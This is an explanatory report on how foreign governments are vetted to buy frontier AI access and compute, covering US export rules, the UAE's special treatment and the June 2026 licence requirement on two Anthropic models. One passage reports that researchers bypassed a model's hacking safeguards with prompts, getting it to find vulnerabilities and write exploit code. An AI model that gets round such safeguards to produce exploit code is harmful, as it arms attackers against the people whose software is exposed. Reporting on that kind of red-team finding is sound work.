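# Vetting which foreign governments may buy frontier AI access and compute

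## What is sold, who buys and who decides

Foreign governments buy access to frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and compute, which is the chips, servers and data centres that train and run them. The sellers are few and mostly American. Some are developers, which train the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Others are partners, which are the chip makers, cloud companies and data-centre operators through which a developer's product reaches a foreign buyer. Vetting means deciding which governments these companies may supply, with what and on what terms. US export law governs part of this, mainly decisions about chips, and company policy and private contracts govern most of the rest.

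How much a reviewer needs to know about a government depends first on what the government wants to buy, because the seller can reverse some sales later but not others.

### Four kinds of purchase

The most limited access a government can buy is an account or a connection through an application programming interface (API), which lets the government's own software send requests to a model. The model stays on servers run by the developer or its cloud provider, and the government receives only the model's answers. The developer can therefore cap usage, monitor for abuse as far as the contract allows, and close the account at short notice.

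Export law has mostly not restricted such accounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over the cloud fell outside its regulations, and said so again in 2014. More generally, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has historically seen no export where a company lets foreigners use commercial software on an American server, provided that they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. A November 2026 rule narrows that position for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, but leaves it unchanged for most other customers.

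A restricted high-capability model often reaches the buyer through the same kind of connection, but the developer chooses each customer individually because the model could do serious damage if misused. The best-known case is Anthropic's Mythos, which has strong hacking skills. Axios, in *Trump puts allies on notice*, reported in mid-2026 that Anthropic and the US administration were continuing Project Glasswing, a programme that Anthropic had said would give Mythos to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The European Commission was then still negotiating for access and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Both the developer and the Commerce Department can cut off a buyer's access. The department kept that power when it lifted the June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models.

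Some governments want the model to run inside their own borders so that sensitive data never leaves the country. Abu Dhabi bought a service of this kind in November 2026. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a pilot in which OpenAI's models help officials check permit and certificate applications against the government's rules, beginning with food imports. The models run on chips in UAE data centres, through what OpenAI calls a local inference service ("inference" means running a trained model). OpenAI also courts governments through its OpenAI for Countries programme.

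With local hosting, how much control the seller keeps depends on who holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the developer's own staff run the servers and keep the weights encrypted, the arrangement is similar to an API with a nearer server, although the building and the people in it come under the host government's law. If the buyer holds the weights, it can run the model without the developer, copy it, and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the seller cannot recall the model by suspending the deal later. Stanciuc does not report which of these arrangements Abu Dhabi has, and the phrase "hosted in the country" could describe either.

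The largest purchase is a data centre full of chips, such as Stargate UAE, the large campus in Abu Dhabi. Whoever runs the data centre decides what the chips do. The operator can run an American developer's model, a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download, or a model of its own, and it can rent spare capacity to third parties. The seller's control after delivery depends on the contract, on whether an American company operates the site, and on export rules that still apply to the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre that obtained its chips lawfully now needs a new licence if it later begins to supply large volumes of compute to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. But such a rule works only if someone notices the change of use. The seller's most practical leverage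 may be future sales, since chips age quickly and a government that wants the next generation has a reason to keep its promises.

Large deals often combine these purchases. A single agreement can cover importing chips, running a developer's model on them and giving ministries accounts to use it. A reviewer then has to assess separately whether each part may go ahead.

### The buyers

A sovereign customer is a foreign government, or a company or fund that it controls. These customers vary. When OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, its customers included, according to Stanciuc, a government department, the emirate's sovereign investor Mubadala, and Inception42, a subsidiary of the AI group G42. G42 is formally a company but has close ties to Abu Dhabi's ruling family.

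The type of buyer affects the risk. A ministry uses what it buys for state work, which may include policing and war. A state-owned company has commercial customers and sometimes foreign shareholders, so it may pass on what it buys. A sovereign wealth fund can be both a customer of the seller and an investor in it. If a private firm is close to the state, outsiders may struggle to tell whose instructions its managers follow.

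BIS drew lines of this sort in July 2026 in a Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which eased exports to the country. The rule divided buyers of advanced computing items, the regulations' category for high-end AI chips and the servers that contain them, as follows.

| Buyer in the UAE | Treatment under the July 2026 rule |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces | No licence needed |
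| State-owned companies, and contractors or grantees of government agencies | Licence needed, unless BIS approves the company by name |
| MGX, an AI investor that Mubadala and G42 founded | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Eight US companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |

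The UAE's armed forces therefore have freer access to AI chips than a state-owned hospital company would. This makes sense if the main worry is diversion, in which an approved buyer passes chips, models or know-how to an unapproved one, but less sense if the worry is what the buyer itself will do.

The exemption applies only if BIS has approved the ultimate consignee, the party that finally receives the goods, and every end user. The purchaser and any intermediary do not need approval. A ministry that bought chips for a state-owned operator to use would therefore not qualify unless BIS had approved the operator. G42 and Core42 hold the exemption on unusual terms. BIS expects them to become US companies by April 2027, and if they do not, they must apply for approval like anyone else.

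### The three deciders

The US government, the developer and the partner can each say no, though to different things.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues or refuses export licences, but it does not act alone. When a company in the UAE asks to join the approved list, the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS had even less say over the November 2026 rule. It announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI of every kind.) The officials who judge a buyer's application may change from one year to the next. A licence permits a sale but does not oblige anyone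 to make one.

A developer can decline to offer its service in a whole country, which then becomes an unsupported region. It can also refuse a particular agency, withhold its most capable model, forbid certain uses in the contract, and end the service if the customer breaks the terms. These controls apply only to the developer's own models. A government with its own chips can turn to a competitor, or download an open model and run it without anyone's permission.

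The partner can refuse to sell the chips, rent out the servers or build the site. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires partners that run data centres, export chips or make them abroad to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by persons in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The weakness is that partners earn their money from the sales they must question.

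Few sales need the consent of all three. An ordinary API account needs the developer's agreement and, in most cases, no licence. A shipment of bare chips needs the partner's consent and sometimes that of BIS, but not the developer's. A deal gives all three something to refuse only if it combines a frontier model with new chips in the buyer's country. Buyers would like a say too. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the UAE, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in setting the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

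### How US export rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Under *Part 738* of the EAR, BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of the items over which it has licensing authority. Each entry has a code and one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. AI chips fall mainly under the codes 3A090 and 4A090. An exporter first finds the item on the list, then asks where it is going, who will use it and for what. Any of those answers can mean the exporter needs a licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular export.

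When an export requires a licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still approve it, and the review policy determines how hard approval is to get. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant can persuade it otherwise. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application on its facts. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from the first policy to the second for China and Macau, subject to conditions. The chips still needed a licence after the change, but an exporter's chances of getting one were quite different.

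A licence exception lets a class of exports go ahead without an application. The exporter decides whether the sale meets the conditions, certifies that it does by using the exception, and must keep records. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected its July 2026 changes for the UAE, which opened several exceptions, to save about 50 licence applications a year. Exceptions carry a risk for the buyer, because *Part 740* allows BIS to withdraw any of them without notice. BIS can halt a shipment at any stage, and if the goods are at sea it can order the carrier to unload them at any port of call.

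Which exceptions apply depends largely on the destination's country group, and a country can be in several groups. Group B includes most of the world. Group A:5, the most favoured, includes Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. Group D covers countries that raise particular concerns, such as missile technology (D:4) or a US arms embargo (D:5, which includes China). Until July 2026 the UAE was in Group B but also in D:3 (chemical and biological concerns) and D:4, so, for example, an American company could not use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile technology controls at a UAE defence fair.

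The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then moved the UAE from both D groups to A:5. In the UAE, however, the main exception that comes with A:5 membership, Strategic Trade Authorization, is open only to approved entities, according to a footnote to the country's entry in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*. Germany's entry has no such footnote. Saudi Arabia remains in Group D.

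The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers who owns the buyer as well as where the buyer is located. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates that an exporter needs a licence to send these items to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the company itself operates. An exporter therefore needs a licence to supply a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Germany, even though Germany is in A:5.

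### The order of the checks

A reviewer who wanted to vet a government buyer thoroughly could put these questions, roughly in this order:

1. What will the buyer receive, and who will hold the weights and the chips afterwards?
2. Does US law allow these chips to go to this place, this buyer and this use?
3. If the deal includes a model, may the developer supply that model abroad?
4. Does an adversary state own or control the buyer, or could the goods reach one by diversion?
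5. What is the country's regime type, meaning how it is governed, from liberal democracy to closed autocracy, and should that count?
6. What is the buyer's human rights record, and what harm could this particular agency do with the product?
7. What terms would keep the risk tolerable, and who could enforce them?
8. Do the people who decide stand to gain from a yes?

The legal questions come early because a no to one of them ends the review before much work is done. The later questions call for more judgement and require knowledge of the particular agency and deal. No public rule requires anyone to ask all eight. The EAR require an exporter to work through the second and fourth, and also the third where BIS controls the model. A seller relies largely on its own policies for the fifth and sixth, and it can change those policies. The seventh is a matter for negotiation.

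## Checking whether US law allows the chips to be shipped

Before shipping AI servers abroad, an exporter has to establish where they are going, where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, and whose computing they will do. In most of the world, an ordinary government buyer raises no problems on these points, and the exporter doesn't have to contact BIS. Sales to the Gulf are different because Saudi buyers need a licence and, since July 2026, the UAE has had a set of rules that apply only to it.

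### Where a licence is needed

The tightest controls apply to the most powerful AI chips, which fall under the code 3A090.a, and to computers containing them, which fall under 4A090.a. Less powerful data-centre chips fall under 3A090.b, and computers containing them fall under 4A090.b. Some servers belong in another part of the Commerce Control List, for example because they encrypt data. If such a server contains a controlled chip, it gets a code ending in ".z" so that the chip rules still apply to it.

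The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the list of destinations in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule restored the licence requirement for countries in groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 and D:5. Countries that are also in one of the favoured groups, A:5 or A:6, are exempt, including Israel, which is in D:4. BIS then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

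In the five added countries, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive the chips without a licence if the exporter files reports. A Brazilian ministry that wants its own servers needs its supplier to get a licence, but Microsoft's Brazilian subsidiary could receive identical machines without one and sell the ministry computing time on them.

Two further tests apply in every country. The first concerns whether the buyer has a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and the second concerns what a data centre does with its chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. That measure multiplies a chip's peak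 speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A large Gulf campus could exceed that with a tiny part of its capacity. BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several buildings.

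Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter that ignores obvious signs of a hidden Chinese customer can still break the law.

BIS's November rule also lists possible consequences for a country that tolerates evasion, including import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a move to a more restrictive country group. These matter to a sovereign customer because they could affect every other company in the country.

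No licence is needed outside these categories. If Kenya's government wants to buy a hall full of Nvidia servers for its own use, BIS makes no decision about Kenya. The legal check covers only a limited set of destinations and corporate families, so most governments never go through it.

### From a worldwide rule to a list of countries

Until November 2026, the written law covered much more than BIS enforced, because nobody enforced a rule that the Biden administration had issued in its last week.

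BIS had begun restricting AI chips in October 2022, mainly to keep them from China. A year later it extended the licence requirement to groups D:1 and D:4, which brought in the Gulf states, partly because chips might pass through them to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, went much further and required a licence for advanced chips everywhere. It then sorted the world into three tiers that determined how easily a buyer could get one or do without:

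- The United States and 18 close allies, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could have chips with few limits.
- Arms-embargoed countries and Macau remained almost entirely shut out.
- Everyone else, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, could buy up to a cap.

The cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could get its cap doubled. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards the cap.

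The rule also had an approval process for trusted data-centre operators. A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies with a general approval could build in middle-tier countries without using up those countries' caps, as long as it kept no more than 7 percent of its total AI computing power in any one of them. An operator from a middle-tier country could apply for a separate approval with its own, higher limit. The caps therefore restricted governments that wanted to own their chips more than those willing to rent from an American cloud company.

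Critics attacked the middle tier in particular. Nvidia and several governments that regarded themselves as friends of the United States opposed the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Kharon, a sanctions and trade-risk data firm, noted that BIS had adopted the industry's criticisms. BIS argued that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

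The instruction to staff did not repeal the regulation, so for the next 18 months the EAR still required a licence for advanced chips worldwide. BIS enforced the requirement only for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for companies with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Someone shipping chips to Brazil in 2025 was relying on a promise of non-enforcement that BIS could have withdrawn with another press release. The uncertainty was still causing problems in May 2026, when BIS published guidance on what it was enforcing. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS had to add that genuine data-centre operators could keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

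The Commerce Department drafted the promised replacement for the diffusion rule but withdrew it in March 2026. The draft graded each purchase by size, with thresholds at 1,000 and 200,000 chips, whereas the diffusion rule had counted a country's total. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the diffusion rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

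The November rule removed the worldwide licence requirement from the regulations. It kept the foreign direct product rule, which has worldwide reach and extends the EAR to chips made abroad with American technology. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so without that provision BIS would have little authority over a shipment straight from a Taiwanese factory to Riyadh.

The end of the diffusion rule removed any general limit on quantity. Under a May 2025 agreement between the United States and the UAE, Abu Dhabi is to have a one-gigawatt AI data centre as part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster. A one-gigawatt site can hold several hundred thousand chips, each considerably faster than an H100, which is many times the cap the rule would have set for the UAE. Under the rule, an American company with general approval could still have built a very large site there, but a site owned by the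 Emirati state would have needed special permission to reach that size. BIS can still write a limit into an individual licence, but it has no obvious way to set one when a sale needs no licence.

### What the UAE rule changed

The UAE rule of July 2026 made two separate changes that are easy to confuse because they took effect on the same day. It improved the UAE's place in the country groups, which matters mostly for military and industrial goods. It also created a list of buyers who may receive AI chips without a licence.

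The UAE's move out of groups D:3 and D:4 and into A:5 makes more licence exceptions available. It also ends two restrictions aimed at missile programmes. Exporters no longer need a licence merely because an otherwise uncontrolled item will go into an Emirati rocket or drone with a range of 300 kilometres or more, and Americans are freer to help with such projects. Items that the Commerce Control List controls still need a licence or an exception.

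Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) is the most valuable exception for approved buyers. It covers goods that BIS controls for any of six reasons: national security, chemical and biological weapons, nuclear proliferation, regional stability, crime control, and "significant items". The Federal Register text mentions military items, commercial satellites, and equipment for oil and gas production, desalination and nuclear power. It also mentions thermal imaging cameras, which data-centre operators want for security.

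The inclusion of crime control matters because that category covers police equipment and is the part of the EAR most closely tied to human rights. An Emirati government agency that buys an eligible item in this category under STA receives it without the review a licence application would involve.

#### The chip clause

Moving the UAE from country group D:4 to A:5 would by itself have opened it completely to AI chips, because BIS was then enforcing the licence requirement only for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The rule prevents this by keeping a licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for approved buyers. For the most powerful chips, BIS announced that it would keep enforcing the worldwide requirement in the UAE, although it was not doing so in other A:5 countries. For less powerful chips, BIS added the UAE to the regulation by name.

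That drafting became awkward in November, when BIS repealed the worldwide requirement that its control of the top chips in the UAE relied on. BIS did not present the November rule as a relaxation for the Gulf. In the rule's summary, it describes the licence requirement for the five added countries as "in addition to the current license requirements", which suggests that it meant the July arrangement to continue. An exporter with an unlisted Emirati customer would be safer assuming that the arrangement still applies.

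#### The list of approved buyers

The list is a new supplement to Part 740 of the EAR. It has entries for government agencies, G42 and Core42, and eight American companies, but who benefits depends on several details.

The rule approves government agencies as a class and names only the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces as examples. It does not define "agency" or settle whether "government agencies of the UAE" includes the departments of a single emirate. This matters because the UAE is a federation, and the government of Abu Dhabi holds much of the country's money and does much of its AI spending.

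The rule excludes state-owned corporations without giving a reason, though the risk of resale is a plausible one. Excluded companies can still ask BIS for approval, as can private ones. If the government approves, BIS must tell the company within five days and start adding it to the list. The approval can cover chips, STA goods or both.

The eight American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Their approval covers chips and STA, extends to their subsidiaries and has no end date. G42 and Core42 have approval for chips only. The entry for G42 includes one affiliate, G42 Cloud Technology, but unlike the American companies' approval, G42's does not extend to other subsidiaries. A cautious exporter would want BIS to confirm that the approval covers a newer G42 business, such as the Inception42 subsidiary that signed with OpenAI in November, before shipping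 to it.

The rest of the EAR still applies to everyone on the list, including the Part 744 controls on particular end uses and end users. For example, an approved ministry could not have the chips for a forbidden weapons programme, and an approved cloud company could not use them to serve a large Chinese customer without a licence.

#### The April 2027 deadline

The G42 and Core42 approval ends on 6 April 2027, according to the official text, which gives that date both times it mentions the deadline. That is 270 days after the rule took effect on 10 July 2026. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly gives 10 April 2027, possibly because that is 270 days after the Federal Register published the rule on 14 July. Morgan Lewis gives 6 April but also says the approval expires 270 days after that date, which would be at the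 start of 2028.

BIS expects the two companies to become American by then, but the rule does not define what that involves, as Morgan Lewis points out. It could mean incorporating in the United States, moving the headquarters there, or having American owners, and these would have very different effects on who controls G42. For example, a company can register in Delaware in a day without changing its shareholders.

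BIS's explanatory text also differs from the regulation itself. The binding note beneath the list does not mention becoming a US company. Under that note, the approval "shall automatically expire" on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice. On a literal reading, G42 could complete the whole change and still lose its place if BIS did nothing. The decision therefore stays with BIS, which gives the US government some leverage until April 2027 and makes long-term planning difficult for G42.

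#### Effects beyond trade

Approval can also make it easier for a buyer to invest in the United States. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks, requires advance notice of some deals involving sensitive technology. A deal is exempt if the investor could receive that technology under STA. Egan and colleagues expect companies on the new list to face fewer compulsory filings. Morgan Lewis's narrower reading fits the text better. The firm expects that, among Emirati investors, only the government will benefit for now, because G42 and Core42 do not have STA.

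The public had no chance to comment on any of this beforehand. Export control rules are exempt from the usual notice and comment procedure, and BIS put the UAE rule into effect four days before publishing it in the Federal Register. The November rule took effect the day it was published, though BIS is taking comments on it until January 2027.

### The reasons BIS gave

BIS explained the UAE's new status in two paragraphs. Its reasons were:

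- decades of cooperation against Iran and the armed groups it supports, including Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis
- the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in September 2024
- its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, a recent US military operation
- its position as a trading hub and the largest US trading partner in the Middle East
- Emirati investment in the United States, which BIS values at more than $1 trillion
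- the technology agreement of May 2025
- the UAE's own system of export controls, and its cooperation with the BIS officer stationed there

Neither regime type nor human rights is among them, or among the criteria for adding a company to the list. BIS weighs American security and foreign policy interests, the applicant's ability to follow export rules, and its record of doing so. The phrase "foreign policy interests" is broad enough that an official could consider a buyer's conduct at home, but the rule doesn't require this.

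Most of the reasons concern what the UAE does for the United States. Only the last bears directly on whether the chips will stay where they are sent, and BIS offers little evidence for it. BIS calls the UAE "a regional leader" in trade controls but doesn't report how many inspections its officer carries out, how often goods turn out to be missing, or how many smugglers the Emirati authorities have prosecuted. BIS lists the country's role as a trading hub as a reason for better treatment, but that role also makes diversion easier, as BIS acknowledges when it mentions illicit buyers who might exploit the UAE's transport network.

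BIS's decision to withhold STA from most Emirati companies may reflect caution about diversion or, equally, a wish to keep something back for later negotiations. The rule's text supports both readings.

BIS has set far more specific conditions for chips going to China and Macau. Under its January 2026 policy, published in the Federal Register, a company's shipments of a product to the two destinations may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. The sale must not take factory capacity away from chips for US buyers, and the buyer must check its own customers strictly enough to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The July rule contains no published quantity limit or customer-checking condition of this kind for the approved Emirati buyers, although they can receive more powerful chips. One would expect tougher conditions for China, since the United States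 regards it as its main rival.

The list of restricted countries follows the same priorities. Brazil, a democracy, joined it in November because of diversion risk, while many authoritarian governments outside group D and the group of five remain free to buy. An outsider can therefore infer something from a licence requirement about where BIS thinks chips may be diverted, but almost nothing about how a government treats its own people.

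### Five orders for the same servers

Suppose five buyers in the Gulf each order the same racks of Nvidia's best chips. Each will install them in its own data centre and use them itself. None has a Chinese parent or plans to sell computing power to Chinese companies. The answers below on whether US law allows each shipment assume the July terms and that Saudi Arabia is still in group D:4.

| Buyer | Licence needed? | Why |
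|---|---|---|
| An Emirati ministry | No | BIS has approved government agencies as a class |
| An Emirati state oil company | Yes | State-owned companies are outside that approval |
| G42 | No, until 6 April 2027 | BIS has approved it by name, for a limited time |
| Microsoft's Emirati subsidiary | No | Microsoft's approval extends to its subsidiaries |
| Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company | Yes | Saudi Arabia is in D:4 and has no list of approved buyers |

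The ministry's answer depends on it running the servers itself, which few ministries do. If a contractor owns and operates the data centre, the ministry needs to choose one already on the list, such as G42 or Microsoft, or have its supplier apply for a licence. In practice, the rule steers government work towards the ten named companies.

BIS advertises STA as a way to supply equipment for oil and gas production, but a state oil company like this one cannot use it without separate approval. For AI, the company can more simply rent computing power from Microsoft's data centre in the UAE, because the November limits on remote access do not apply to an Emirati customer. It would get much the same computing, though it would not own the chips and Microsoft could cut it off. This result is sensible if BIS's concern is physical diversion, but it does little to help a reviewer who is worried about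 what the company will compute.

The approval covers G42's receipt of chips, and the rule does not require the company to return them after the approval lapses in April 2027. G42 therefore has a reason to take delivery of as many as it can before then. After the approval lapses, BIS would still have influence over the next generation of chips, transfers within the UAE, and new uses that need a licence.

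The American subsidiary has the easiest route, but only because Microsoft is one of the eight. A smaller US cloud company that is not on the list needs a licence to equip a site in Abu Dhabi, but not in Malaysia or Brazil, where the exclusion covers any business headquartered in the United States. Some American companies therefore find it harder to supply a country that BIS has just promoted to its most favoured group than one it has just marked as a diversion risk.

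Humain needs a licence whatever its record, as would the Saudi defence ministry. This need not stop the sale, and the US government approved chips for Humain in November 2025. But BIS can examine each order, ask about the data centre and attach conditions, which it does not do when an Emirati ministry buys. BIS may therefore supervise a licensed buyer more closely than one it considers more trustworthy.

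All five answers depend on how the exporter describes the transaction. The seller has to find out who will receive the servers and who will use them, then check those names against the list. This is easy in a simple purchase. But when a ministry, a state fund, a data-centre operator and a foreign developer share one building, the seller, which wants the sale to go through, has to judge who counts as an end user.

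### The American AI Exports Program

The Commerce Department also promotes the sales that BIS restricts. President Trump's Executive Order 14320 of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, through which the government picks bundles of American AI technology and helps sell them abroad.

The process starts when companies form a consortium and propose a "full-stack" package, meaning everything a customer needs to run AI: chips and servers, storage and networking, systems for preparing data, models, security measures, and applications for particular fields such as health care or farming. The consortium must name the countries or regions it wants to sell to, explain who would build, own and operate the data centres, and state what federal help it is requesting.

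The Secretary of Commerce chooses among the proposals after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the White House's science office. A successful proposal becomes a priority package, and the group behind it can then seek government loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic support. A committee led by the State Department coordinates this support.

The order does not rank countries or set a minimum standard for a buyer's government. A country comes under consideration because a consortium sees a market there. The order's stated aim is to spread American technology and reduce the world's dependence on AI from adversaries, so a government could be a more attractive target because it might otherwise buy Chinese equipment. This conflicts with the diversion check, which counts close ties to Chinese suppliers as a warning.

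The order requires each package to comply with export controls and end-user rules, as Morgan Lewis notes. A priority package for Riyadh would therefore still need a BIS licence for its chips, although the officials reviewing the application would know that their own department had already endorsed the sale.

Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington gives other Gulf states or strategic partners similar treatment. For Saudi Arabia, that would mean a more favourable country group, a list of approved buyers, and licence requirements for all other buyers. As of early December 2026, BIS had not extended the model to any other country. Its one major change since the summer, the November rule, added licence requirements.

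## Checking whether the most capable models may be supplied abroad

A chip exporter can check the destination and the buyer against published regulations, but nothing comparable exists for frontier models. An ordinary account with an American developer usually needs no export licence, wherever the customer is. For 18 days in June 2026, however, the Commerce Department required a licence before foreigners could use two of Anthropic's models. It published no criteria and can impose the requirement again. A foreign government that wants a restricted model therefore needs the developer's approval and has to hope that US officials don't object.

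### Anthropic's limited release

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it to only about 50 organisations, through Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix those flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tested it on a simulated 32-step network attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

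Anthropic chose the members itself. Later in April an unnamed official told the *Wall Street Journal* that the White House opposed a plan to expand from about 50 organisations to 120. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, the official cited the risk of misuse and Anthropic's lack of computing power to serve more users without degrading the service that federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, already had. The second reason applies even if the new users could be trusted, and in effect the White House wanted the US government to have priority.

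Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations on 2 June, after what its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) called several weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others.

President Trump issued an executive order on frontier models the same day. Under the order, developers may give the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access, according to S&P Global (2026). The scheme is voluntary. A classified threshold determines which models it covers, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

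### The letter of 12 June

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing members.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An administration official told the news site Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Its article *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reports that this led to the export controls.

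On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it must apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer of either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The requirement applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those working for Anthropic in the United States.

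Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

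### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which BIS can tell one company, in private, that it needs a licence for something the published rules may not cover. He cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the department to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
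- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Lawyers doubted that these powers extended far enough. They first questioned whether the EAR cover models at all. The regulations control "technology", meaning information required to develop, produce or use an item. The diffusion rule had covered model weights, but Mayer Brown said Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The firm also said the letter did not identify the item that Mythos 5 or Fable 5 was required to develop, produce or use.

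It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. BIS had long advised companies that remote use of software generally is not. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, and this suggests the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the same reasoning to foreigners inside the United States. Giving them controlled technology counts as an export to their home country only if the company "releases" the technology to them, and a Fable user sees the model's answers but never its weights or code.

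The government's best reply is probably that distillation can move some of a model's ability abroad without the weights. In distillation, someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers by comparing this to ordinary software. An engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from the version of a program that a computer runs to the version its programmers wrote, yet the EAR exclude the version that a computer runs from the rule on releases to foreigners. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make sharing that version a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

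The letter's scope was another problem. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But section 744.22 concerns particular countries, and Lutnick used it to require licences for Canadian civilians as well as Chinese military officers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, with the question of whether the section could be used so broadly still unresolved.

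A government that wants the weights on its own servers would have a weaker case against a licence requirement. The *Harvard Law Review* essay concedes that giving someone the weights probably releases the technology.

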